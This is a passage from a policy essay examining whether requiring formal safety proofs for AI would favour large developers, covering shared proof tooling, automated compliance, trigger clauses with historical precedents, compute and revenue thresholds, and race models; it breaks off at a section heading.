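Dalrymple and colleagues use this argument to show that developers would have less reason to skip safety work. The argument answers the objection about competition only if different companies share the groundwork. If every developer had to build its own, an incumbent that released 100 systems would pay $3 million for each, while an entrant that released two would pay $101 million for each. Spreading costs within a company therefore helps incumbents, and entrants benefit only if they can use groundwork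 someone else has paid for.

An entrant with full access would still have to pay for some of the work. The table applies the argument to the costs of a proof requirement.

| Cost | What developers could share | What each would still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | General rules and formal definitions of terms such as "harm" | Adapting them to its product |
| World model | Models of common parts, such as standard sensors | Modelling its own setting |
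| Proof | Provers, verified components and libraries of proved facts | Proving whatever is new in its system |
| Toolchain qualification | Nearly all of it, if developers use the same tools | Any tools of its own |
| Outside review | One review of the shared parts | Review of everything it added |
| Delay | Nothing | The whole wait |
| Renewed proof | Proofs of shared parts that have not changed | Proofs that depend on the change |

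How much each developer must still do alone depends on the product. One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is an AI that translates programs between programming languages. The new program must do the same thing as the old one and avoid certain kinds of security flaw. Two companies selling such translators could share most of that specification. Another example is a household robot, whose world model has to cover many home layouts as well as the robot's own physical limits. A company with an unusual robot would have to do much of that modelling alone.

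Sharing proofs would help entrants that copy familiar designs more than those with new ideas. Proof libraries will probably cover the designs that established companies already use, so an entrant with a new design would have to prove more from scratch.

### Automating the rest

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work in the table's last column. In one method they describe for training an AI prover, language models would translate the existing literature in mathematics and computer science into formal statements, which the prover would try to prove. Each success would become training data for both the translator and the prover. AI could also draft specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. It could write world models too, but making these predict accurately would be a major challenge. AI provers have improved a great deal since the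 paper appeared in 2024.

In a broader argument about the cost of regulation, the lawyers O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI will be able to do many of the tasks that AI rules require. They call this automated compliance. Their examples in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* include attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety evaluations, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators.

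They do not discuss formal proofs, but proof search seems to suit automation better than most of these tasks. It happens entirely on a computer, and the proof checker catches any mistake in the proof, whereas a transparency report written by AI still needs a careful reader.

O'Keefe and Frazier think that cheap compliance would reduce the advantage of large firms. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier gives the example of updating a privacy policy, which might cost a start-up $5,000 in outside legal fees when a typical start-up spends about $55,000 a month. If software could do the same job for a few dollars, an in-house legal department would matter much less.

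Some burdens of a proof requirement would remain, and outside review and any fixed waiting period would be the hardest to automate. If a rule requires human testers, AI cannot replace them, and if it requires a six-month wait before release, AI cannot shorten it. Companies would also lose whatever they could have earned by using the same money and staff elsewhere.

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm predicts that compliance will become so cheap that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Small businesses would benefit through low-cost consultancies that use AI. Ohm surveyed the European Union's AI Act and concluded that AI could do at least part of the work for every obligation that critics call burdensome. He expects a few costs to remain, such as those of running the AI agents and following rules that require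 people to consult each other.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger. They also point out that costs have not yet reached zero, so Ohm's forecast does little to help lawmakers decide what to do until they do.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a compliance cost. Ohm counts paperwork and due diligence, including work that takes judgement, but not changes to the product itself. O'Keefe and Frazier also count the cost of re-engineering a product to meet a standard.

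If a system already meets the specification, finding the proof resembles due diligence and could become very cheap. But Ohm's forecast does not cover the cost of redesigning a system so that it can be verified. Even if the forecast comes true, a proof requirement could ruin a small company.

Some requirements may also be impossible to meet at present, at any price. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose software that would continuously detect and repair violations of AI rules. They expect it to lower costs and remove a barrier to entering markets, and cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. But they acknowledge that some of the necessary tools do not exist, because complying with the rules depends on solving open research problems in areas such as transparency and robustness. Proving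 that a general chatbot never gives harmful advice is also an unsolved problem. Automation would not make such a proof affordable unless AI also solved the underlying research problem.

Cheaper proofs might also lead regulators to require more of them. Ohm warns that automated compliance could encourage needlessly complex laws. If the price of a proof fell by 90% and regulators then required ten times as many, developers would pay as much as before.

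### Waiting until proofs are cheap

To solve the timing problem, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they present it as a political bargain in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents agree to a law that will take effect when a stated condition is met.

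Their example is a bill to restrict the export of AI models that would help an untrained person make a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify which models the law covered. The tool's false positive and false negative rates could not exceed 1%, and it would have to produce a summary that people could easily review. It would also have to be available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model. Unlike a compute threshold, which determines which firms have to pay for compliance, this price ceiling limits how much any firm has to pay.

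A trigger for a proof requirement would have to measure something different. A sound checker does not accept invalid proofs, so the more important error is failing to find a proof for a system that is safe. The trigger should therefore measure how often small developers obtain a proof as well as what they pay. A draft for the United States might contain these terms:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a specification for one class of systems, such as medical advisers. It cannot weaken the specification during the trial.
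2. NIST chooses 40 systems of that class at random. Each has passed existing safety tests and comes from a developer that spends under $10 million a year and employs no verification specialists.
3. At least 36 of the 40 developers obtain a proof within 30 days.
4. None of those 36 pays more than $100,000 for the whole job, including the world model and outside review, or more than $10,000 to renew the proof after a routine update.
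5. At least two suppliers offer the tools to every developer at prices that keep the job under those ceilings. Neither supplier belongs to a large AI developer or to the other supplier.
6. The requirement takes effect for that class 12 months after NIST confirms these results. Until then, NIST repeats the trial every six months.

A $100,000 proof would cost 1% of a developer's $10 million budget. NIST has to set the specification first because otherwise a cheap proof of a trivial property would be enough to trigger the rule. The earlier safety tests matter because an unsafe system might be the reason a developer fails to get a proof.

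O'Keefe and Frazier admit that measuring how much AI lowers costs would be hard, and that predicting what firms would save would be harder. The draft has the same weakness. If 36 of 40 developers in the trial succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%. Suppliers might also give these developers more help than ordinary customers would get.

### Who controls the trigger

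O'Keefe and Frazier's sample text leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. They concede that nothing in it forces the secretary to act, so an administration that disliked regulation could delay the rule for years. A published trial would leave less room for discretion, and the law could let citizens sue if NIST ignored the results. But companies could still try to influence whether the conditions were met.

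California used a similar trigger to control smog. A 1960 law required pollution controls on new vehicles within a year after a state board certified at least two devices, according to the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961). The board had to consider each device's cost before approving it. In 1964 it approved four, which made controls compulsory on vehicles sold from 1966. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* lists the companies behind them, all outside suppliers rather than carmakers. The large carmakers then won approval for their own systems. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued them for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, according to Pop History Dig.

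If that allegation was right, the carmakers wanted to hold the technology back but could not stop outsiders from developing it. A start-up that builds a prover on a large developer's AI model is more vulnerable than those outsiders were, because the developer could cut off its access. In the podcast, O'Keefe replies that antitrust law would probably bar AI companies from agreeing not to build compliance tools, and that start-ups could use open models instead. The smog lawsuit came nine years after California's law, so antitrust enforcement may be too slow to help. Open models offer better protection as long as they are good enough at finding proofs.

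New Jersey's experience was worse. In 2002 its legislature passed *Chapter 130* to promote "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire. Once one production model reached a dealer anywhere in the United States, the attorney general would start a process leading to a ban on the sale of most other handguns. The law set no date for the ban to apply if no smart gun reached a dealer. It stayed in effect from 2003 to 2019, and the state never implemented the ban, according to the gun-control group Giffords.

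In WPG Talk Radio's *Four New NJ Gun Laws, Including Revamped Push for ‘Smart Guns’*, Governor Phil Murphy says the trigger led to threats to boycott any manufacturer working on smart guns, which stifled the guns' development. Weak demand may also have played a part. But the incentive was clearly bad, because the first company to sell a smart gun would have triggered the ban for the whole industry. The first supplier of a cheap prover could face similar pressure from AI developers, who would also be its main customers.

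Large developers might instead want the rule to take effect sooner. One with a good prover of its own could quietly subsidise two small suppliers until they met the price ceiling, then withdraw the money once the rule was in force. Its rivals would have to pay the higher price while its own costs stayed the same. The law could prevent this by suspending the requirement whenever the market price rose above the ceiling, but developers would then be less certain about the rules.

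The European Union recently rejected a trigger partly because of such uncertainty. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, describes the European Commission's proposal. The rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission decided that adequate support existed, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that this left businesses without a fixed deadline, because the Commission could start the countdown early.

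The European Parliament and the member states kept the final dates but dropped the trigger, hoping to make the law clearer and more predictable, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they formally adopted the change in June 2026. A proof trigger would create the same planning problem, which would probably be most severe for a start-up that had to raise money two years ahead.

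### What covers the risk in the meantime

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that waiting until AI can automate compliance is less dangerous than it sounds, because an AI that cannot yet do this is probably less capable, and so less dangerous, than one that can. They limit this argument to risks that grow with general capability, and accept that some dangers may appear before the compliance tools do.

The argument is weaker for proofs. A model could be very good at hacking long before anyone knew how to specify safe behaviour for a general assistant. The trigger would then put the rule into effect for narrow products, such as program translators, but might never do so for the general systems that supporters of proof requirements fear most. Other rules, such as the testing regimes that Congress is considering, would have to cover those systems in the meantime.

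Alan Rozenshtein, the podcast's host, suggests doing without a trigger. Regulators have often ordered carmakers to cut emissions by a fixed date, before the technology to do so existed, and left them to work out how. Frazier's compromise is a trigger with a deadline, so that the rule takes effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if no cheap tool has appeared. A deadline would stop companies from delaying the rule indefinitely. But if proofs were still expensive by then, small developers would face the cost that the trigger was supposed to spare them, unless the law exempted them.

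### What has to be true

For this position to hold, the total cost of a proof has to fall, and small developers have to get the tools that lower it.

Making the search for proofs cheaper lowers the total cost only modestly if most of the money is spent on other work. Suppose a safety proof costs $5 million, with $1 million spent on the search and the rest on the specification, the world model and outside review. If AI made the search 99% cheaper, the developer would still pay $4.01 million.

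Access to the tools matters just as much. If AI cut the whole $5 million bill by 90% for every developer, a small company would pay $500,000. If only incumbents had the tools, they would pay $500,000 while an entrant still paid $5 million, a tenfold difference between companies that used to pay the same.

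## The case for exempting small developers

If the requirement exempted small developers, lawmakers would not need to wait for proofs to become cheap. It could cover only the most powerful systems, whose developers already spend so much on computing that the cost of a proof would hardly affect who can compete. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of frontier AI modelled on aircraft certification, similarly expects the regulator to have few models to handle, because reaching dangerous capabilities takes a large investment.

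The plan only works if dangerous models stay expensive. It also needs a legal definition of "small" that companies cannot easily game.

### What the largest models cost to train

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, but we can estimate it roughly from the amount of computation. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, for $2 an hour. At a realistic efficiency, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million. The table also shows how a $5 million proof would compare with the computing bill.

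| Training compute | Cost of renting the chips | A $5 million proof as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 36% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |

Newer chips would lower these figures. Failed runs, experiments and salaries come on top of them.

In 2024, *Certified Safe* forecast that a developer would spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2027 if trends held. The largest investment in one model had risen from $600,000 in 2017 to over $100 million, and spending was doubling every nine months. David Sacks estimates that today's leading models are trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At the rental price above, that much compute would cost $1.4 billion, so the forecast would have come true slightly early.

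Yet some of the best models cost far less. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That would put the computing bill for each of those models below $140 million. Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions, according to a reply to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

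An entrant needs much more computing power than a single training run takes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving customers. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so an entrant with enough money could still find chips to rent. However, *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of a leading-edge model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. To keep up, a developer that spends $1.4 billion on a model today would need between $5.6 billion and $17 billion in two years, so a $5 million safety proof would add too little to matter.

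Nobody has a complete count of the developers at this level, because most estimates of training compute come from outsiders. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and none was known to be above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The number of developers is smaller, since one company can release several models a year.

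By revenue, the field is much narrower. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies dedicated to building models that were earning at least $1 billion a year in late 2025, not counting conglomerates such as Google and Meta.

### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers have already had to decide which AI developers are big enough to regulate. The table compares their choices with Anthropic's June 2026 framework, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

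| Rule | Status | Training compute | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost above $100 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
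| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

None of these rules requires a safety proof. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", so its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do about safety. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice. A legislature could attach a proof requirement to any of these thresholds.

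Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts and see whether the rule will apply. But it doesn't measure the developer's size, so a start-up that trains a model above the EU's threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

SB 1047 added a cost test based on market prices for cloud computing, and it covered only models that exceeded both limits. This would have protected small developers as computing became cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year, the 10²⁶ FLOP model in the example above would cost $98 million after one year and no longer be covered.

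A revenue test more directly measures a company's ability to pay, but the result depends on how the company counts revenue. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If customers spent $800 million on a developer's model this way and the developer received half, it would be above a $500 million threshold under Anthropic's method and below it under OpenAI's. A revenue test also misses a research company that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing, which is a good reason to include research spending as an alternative test, as Anthropic's framework does.

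Capability is the closest of these measures to what a safety rule is meant to control. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, however little computing power it took. Choosing a test of capability is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on this measure. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

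After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presents their findings and describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for and then choose a threshold that fits, and to keep the power to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. A proof requirement with an exemption has two purposes, covering dangerous systems and sparing small companies, and no single measure serves both well.

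### How fixed lines drift

As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold meant for a few very large companies starts to cover smaller ones. If hardware prices fell by 30% a year, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $24 million in five years instead of $140 million, and the law would then apply to well-funded start-ups. A $5 million proof would add 21% to the cost of training instead of 3.6%.

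Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let more dangerous models stay below the threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the first version and exempt the second, even though they could do the same harm.

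A capability line would cover both versions, but it would also come to cover small developers. Cheaper chips and better algorithms together would cut the cost of training that model from about $560 million to $34 million in two years. Anyone able to raise $34 million could then build a model that needed a proof. Once small companies can afford to build dangerous models, a fixed line cannot cover all such models and still exempt small companies.

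Lawmakers could instead tie the exemption threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of regulated developers roughly constant. But the threshold would rise each year, and models that needed a safety proof in 2026 would be exempt a few years later without being any safer.

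The European Commission can change the EU's threshold as technology improves. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the bill's threshold from 2027, and a California department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year. A regulator with the power to change a threshold would have to choose between raising it to spare start-ups and lowering it to keep covering equally capable models.

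### Dangerous models below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to build a more capable model without using more training compute. They suggest that regulators account for compute savings of up to tenfold from knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A developer can also enlarge an existing model instead of starting from scratch, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

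The largest reductions in training compute come from using more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it work through a problem for longer. Using 100 to 1,000 times more at that stage can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. This would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but an attacker who needed to solve only a few problems might be able to afford it.

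When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10²⁶ FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53 if any of its models had crossed the threshold, but the law's duties for individual models apply only to those above it. McCandlish's claim is the best evidence so far against the assumption in *Certified Safe* that dangerous capabilities require a huge investment. The paper itself lists the possibility that a compute threshold is inadequate among the main challenges for its plan.

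Small companies also often fine-tune another developer's model, training it further on their own data. SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new model only if this extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for testing, but it works badly for proofs, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and the original developer's proof may no longer hold. Exempting cheap fine-tuning would let somebody strip the safeguards from a proved model for a few thousand dollars, but without an exemption, thousands of small firms would need new proofs. The problem would be smaller if the proof covered a separate program that checked the model's outputs, because retraining the model wouldn't change that program.

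### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's response, a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he added that the compute threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, so smaller developers would face costs that richer ones could more easily afford.

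Sacks has a point if compute is the only test, because renting enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's June framework also has a company test, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model well above 10²⁵ FLOP without being covered. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the company test is among those ideas, the bill would exempt most small developers at first.

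Sacks's word "eventually" would still matter. A company whose revenue starts at $30 million and doubles every year passes $500 million in a little over four years. By then it is no longer a small business, but it may still be much smaller than its main rivals.

Adding a revenue test would be a better remedy than raising the compute threshold. A threshold near 10²⁷ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a revenue test would cover many more of them while exempting the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect. The revenue test would also exempt any small company that built an equally dangerous model, which may become more common as costs fall.

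Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, and the developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that, because the bill would not license the evaluators, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If Bullock is right, compliance would be cheap and Sacks's worry about costs would be exaggerated, but the public would get little protection.

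Competition would work better for proofs because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whatever its price. Companies that sell proofs could therefore charge less without lowering the standard. Bullock's warning would still apply to the people who review the specification and the world model.

### Growing into the rule

An exemption creates a sudden cost for any developer that outgrows it. Suppose a rule starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and a start-up plans to spend $13 million on training, which keeps it just below the threshold. If it spends $15 million instead, it must also pay $5 million for a proof. Its total costs rise by $7 million for $2 million of extra training, so it may decide to keep its model small. Companies do react to such thresholds. In France, where several labour rules begin at 50 employees, the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms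 with 49.

The jump is much less serious if the threshold depends on revenue. For a company that has just passed $500 million in sales, a $5 million proof costs 1% of revenue. The company also has some warning under SB 53, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year. But if revenue doubles every year and a proof takes a year to complete, the company has to start work when its sales are about $250 million.

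SB 53 also sets its duties in tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a detailed safety framework. A proof requirement could also have tiers, even though a proof is either valid or not. A mid-sized developer might first have to prove one narrow property, such as that its system cannot send orders to a DNA synthesiser without authorisation. The full specification would apply only once the developer had grown further.

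An exemption would let small companies sell their products legally without safety proofs, but they might still have to pay for proofs if their customers wanted them. A hospital that could buy an AI medical adviser with a proof from a large company might refuse a start-up's adviser without one, and the hospital's insurer might insist on the proof.

### Exemptions and proof-checking chips

An ordinary law can exempt a small company because officials can check its accounts. An exemption is much harder under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which the chip enforces the rule. The chip receives a program, a proof and a specification, none of which shows who owns the chip or how much money the owner makes.

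Compute thresholds do not solve this, because a model's weights do not record how much computation went into them, and the total is not easy to measure from the chips used in training either. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip would take almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 10,000 chips would take about ten months. Each chip would do only a tiny part of the work, so detecting that the whole job had crossed the threshold would require a trustworthy count shared across the chips.

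A regulator could give small developers a digital certificate that let them use the chip without a proof. But someone could steal or sell a certificate, and a large company could set up small companies to obtain more of them. Officials would also have to decide who deserved a certificate. This would bring back the discretion over applicants that a proof checker was supposed to remove.

"Risk-commensurate specifications", Tegmark and Omohundro's term for specifications that are stricter where the danger is greater, could benefit small developers without any formal exemption. For example, the specification could depend on the type of hardware. A phone or laptop might need only a proof that its software could not take part in a large training run, while a data-centre chip would require much more. This would help hobbyists and some university laboratories, but it would do little for most AI start-ups,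 which rent the same data-centre chips as large companies.

The specification could also depend on what the program can do. A medical advice program that could only choose from a fixed list of leaflets would need a much simpler proof than a general agent that could write and run code. This would help small companies with narrow products, but not those that wanted to build general models. That seems right for safety, since a developer's lack of money does not make a dangerous system safe.

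### Lower fees, simpler paperwork and test environments

The EU combines its thresholds with milder forms of help for small companies. Under the AI Act, bodies that assess high-risk products must reduce their fees for small and medium-sized firms (generally those with fewer than 250 employees). These firms can submit simplified technical documents, and their maximum fines are lower. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments where companies can develop and test systems before selling them. Access is normally free, and a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith faces no fines under the Act for breaches during the test. The amendments adopted in 2026 extend some of this relief to companies with up to 750 employees.

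Lower fees would help only a little with a proof requirement. If a $5 million proof included a $200,000 fee for outside review, halving the fee would save the developer 2% of the total. Simplified documents would not help with the proof itself, because a proof checker needs every step.

A regulatory sandbox could be more useful. A start-up could try its product with a few customers under supervision and find out whether anyone wanted it before paying for a proof. It could also change the product every month without needing a new proof each time. It would still need a proof before selling more widely, so the sandbox would help much more if the regulator also helped to write the specification or paid for the outside review.

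## The case that fewer developers is an acceptable price

Some people would want a proof requirement even if proofs stayed expensive and exempting small developers left dangerous models uncovered. They think losing some competitors is acceptable to avoid a catastrophe, and that having fewer developers might even be safer, because they would race less and regulators could watch them more closely. Opponents reply that control of very capable AI by a few companies is itself one of the dangers that safety rules should prevent.

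### A model of the race

The classic argument that fewer competitors are safer comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
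4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. The teams' capabilities then tend to be far apart, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

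In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain equals the loss:

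s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose *s* = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The table gives the risk of disaster when *e* is 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

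| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only once the risk is already about 5%, so the exception matters little. AI developers publish test scores and sell models that their rivals can try, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic.

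The model assumes that the winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams choose their own safety level. A proof requirement would change the last assumption. If the law held every team to the same safety level, *s*, the most capable team would win and the risk would be 1 − *s* whether there were two teams or fifty. A proof requirement that worked perfectly would therefore remove the model's case for fewer teams. That case would apply only to dangers that the proof missed, such as a gap in the specification or an accident during training.

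### How much the number matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed as more firms enter. Once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a rival's catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

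The economist Li Gan quantifies the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The paper models a race that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
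|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A shared rule on speed seems to matter far more than the number of labs, but only if it almost stops research for years. If the rule can delay research by at most 12 months, it is only slightly better than losing one of three labs. The 75% figure is an assumption from another group's scenario. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the rule with no limit on delay lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

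A proof requirement would regulate safety rather than speed. In the nearest case in Gan's model, all three labs must raise the share of their computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The risk falls only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. A proof requirement might reduce the risk further if labs had to stop and wait for the proof.

The race may continue even with only two developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research. Under one assumption about how the danger grows, racing at full speed remains a stable outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. A national rule would also not remove rivals abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would leave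 less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

A more basic objection to counting concentration as a benefit of proof requirements is that the developers in the race are the richest ones, so only a proof costing hundreds of millions of dollars would be likely to reduce their number. A cheaper proof would mostly remove smaller companies that were never close to winning.

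### Fewer developers to supervise

A regulator with fewer developers to supervise can spend more time on each. Safety cases, already used in nuclear power and aviation, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue that they suit an industry with few covered developers, because enforcement costs the regulator less and its reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough.

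Suppose a regulator has 40 reviewers, and each developer releases four models a year. The reviewers can spend 24 person-months on each model if there are five developers, but only 2.4 if there are 50.

Under a proof requirement, this would matter only for the specifications and world models, which people must review. Fees could pay for more reviewers, though experts would be hard to find. Buhl and colleagues also treat the small number of developers as a fact about frontier AI, and don't suggest that regulators try to reduce that number.

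### What concentration could cost

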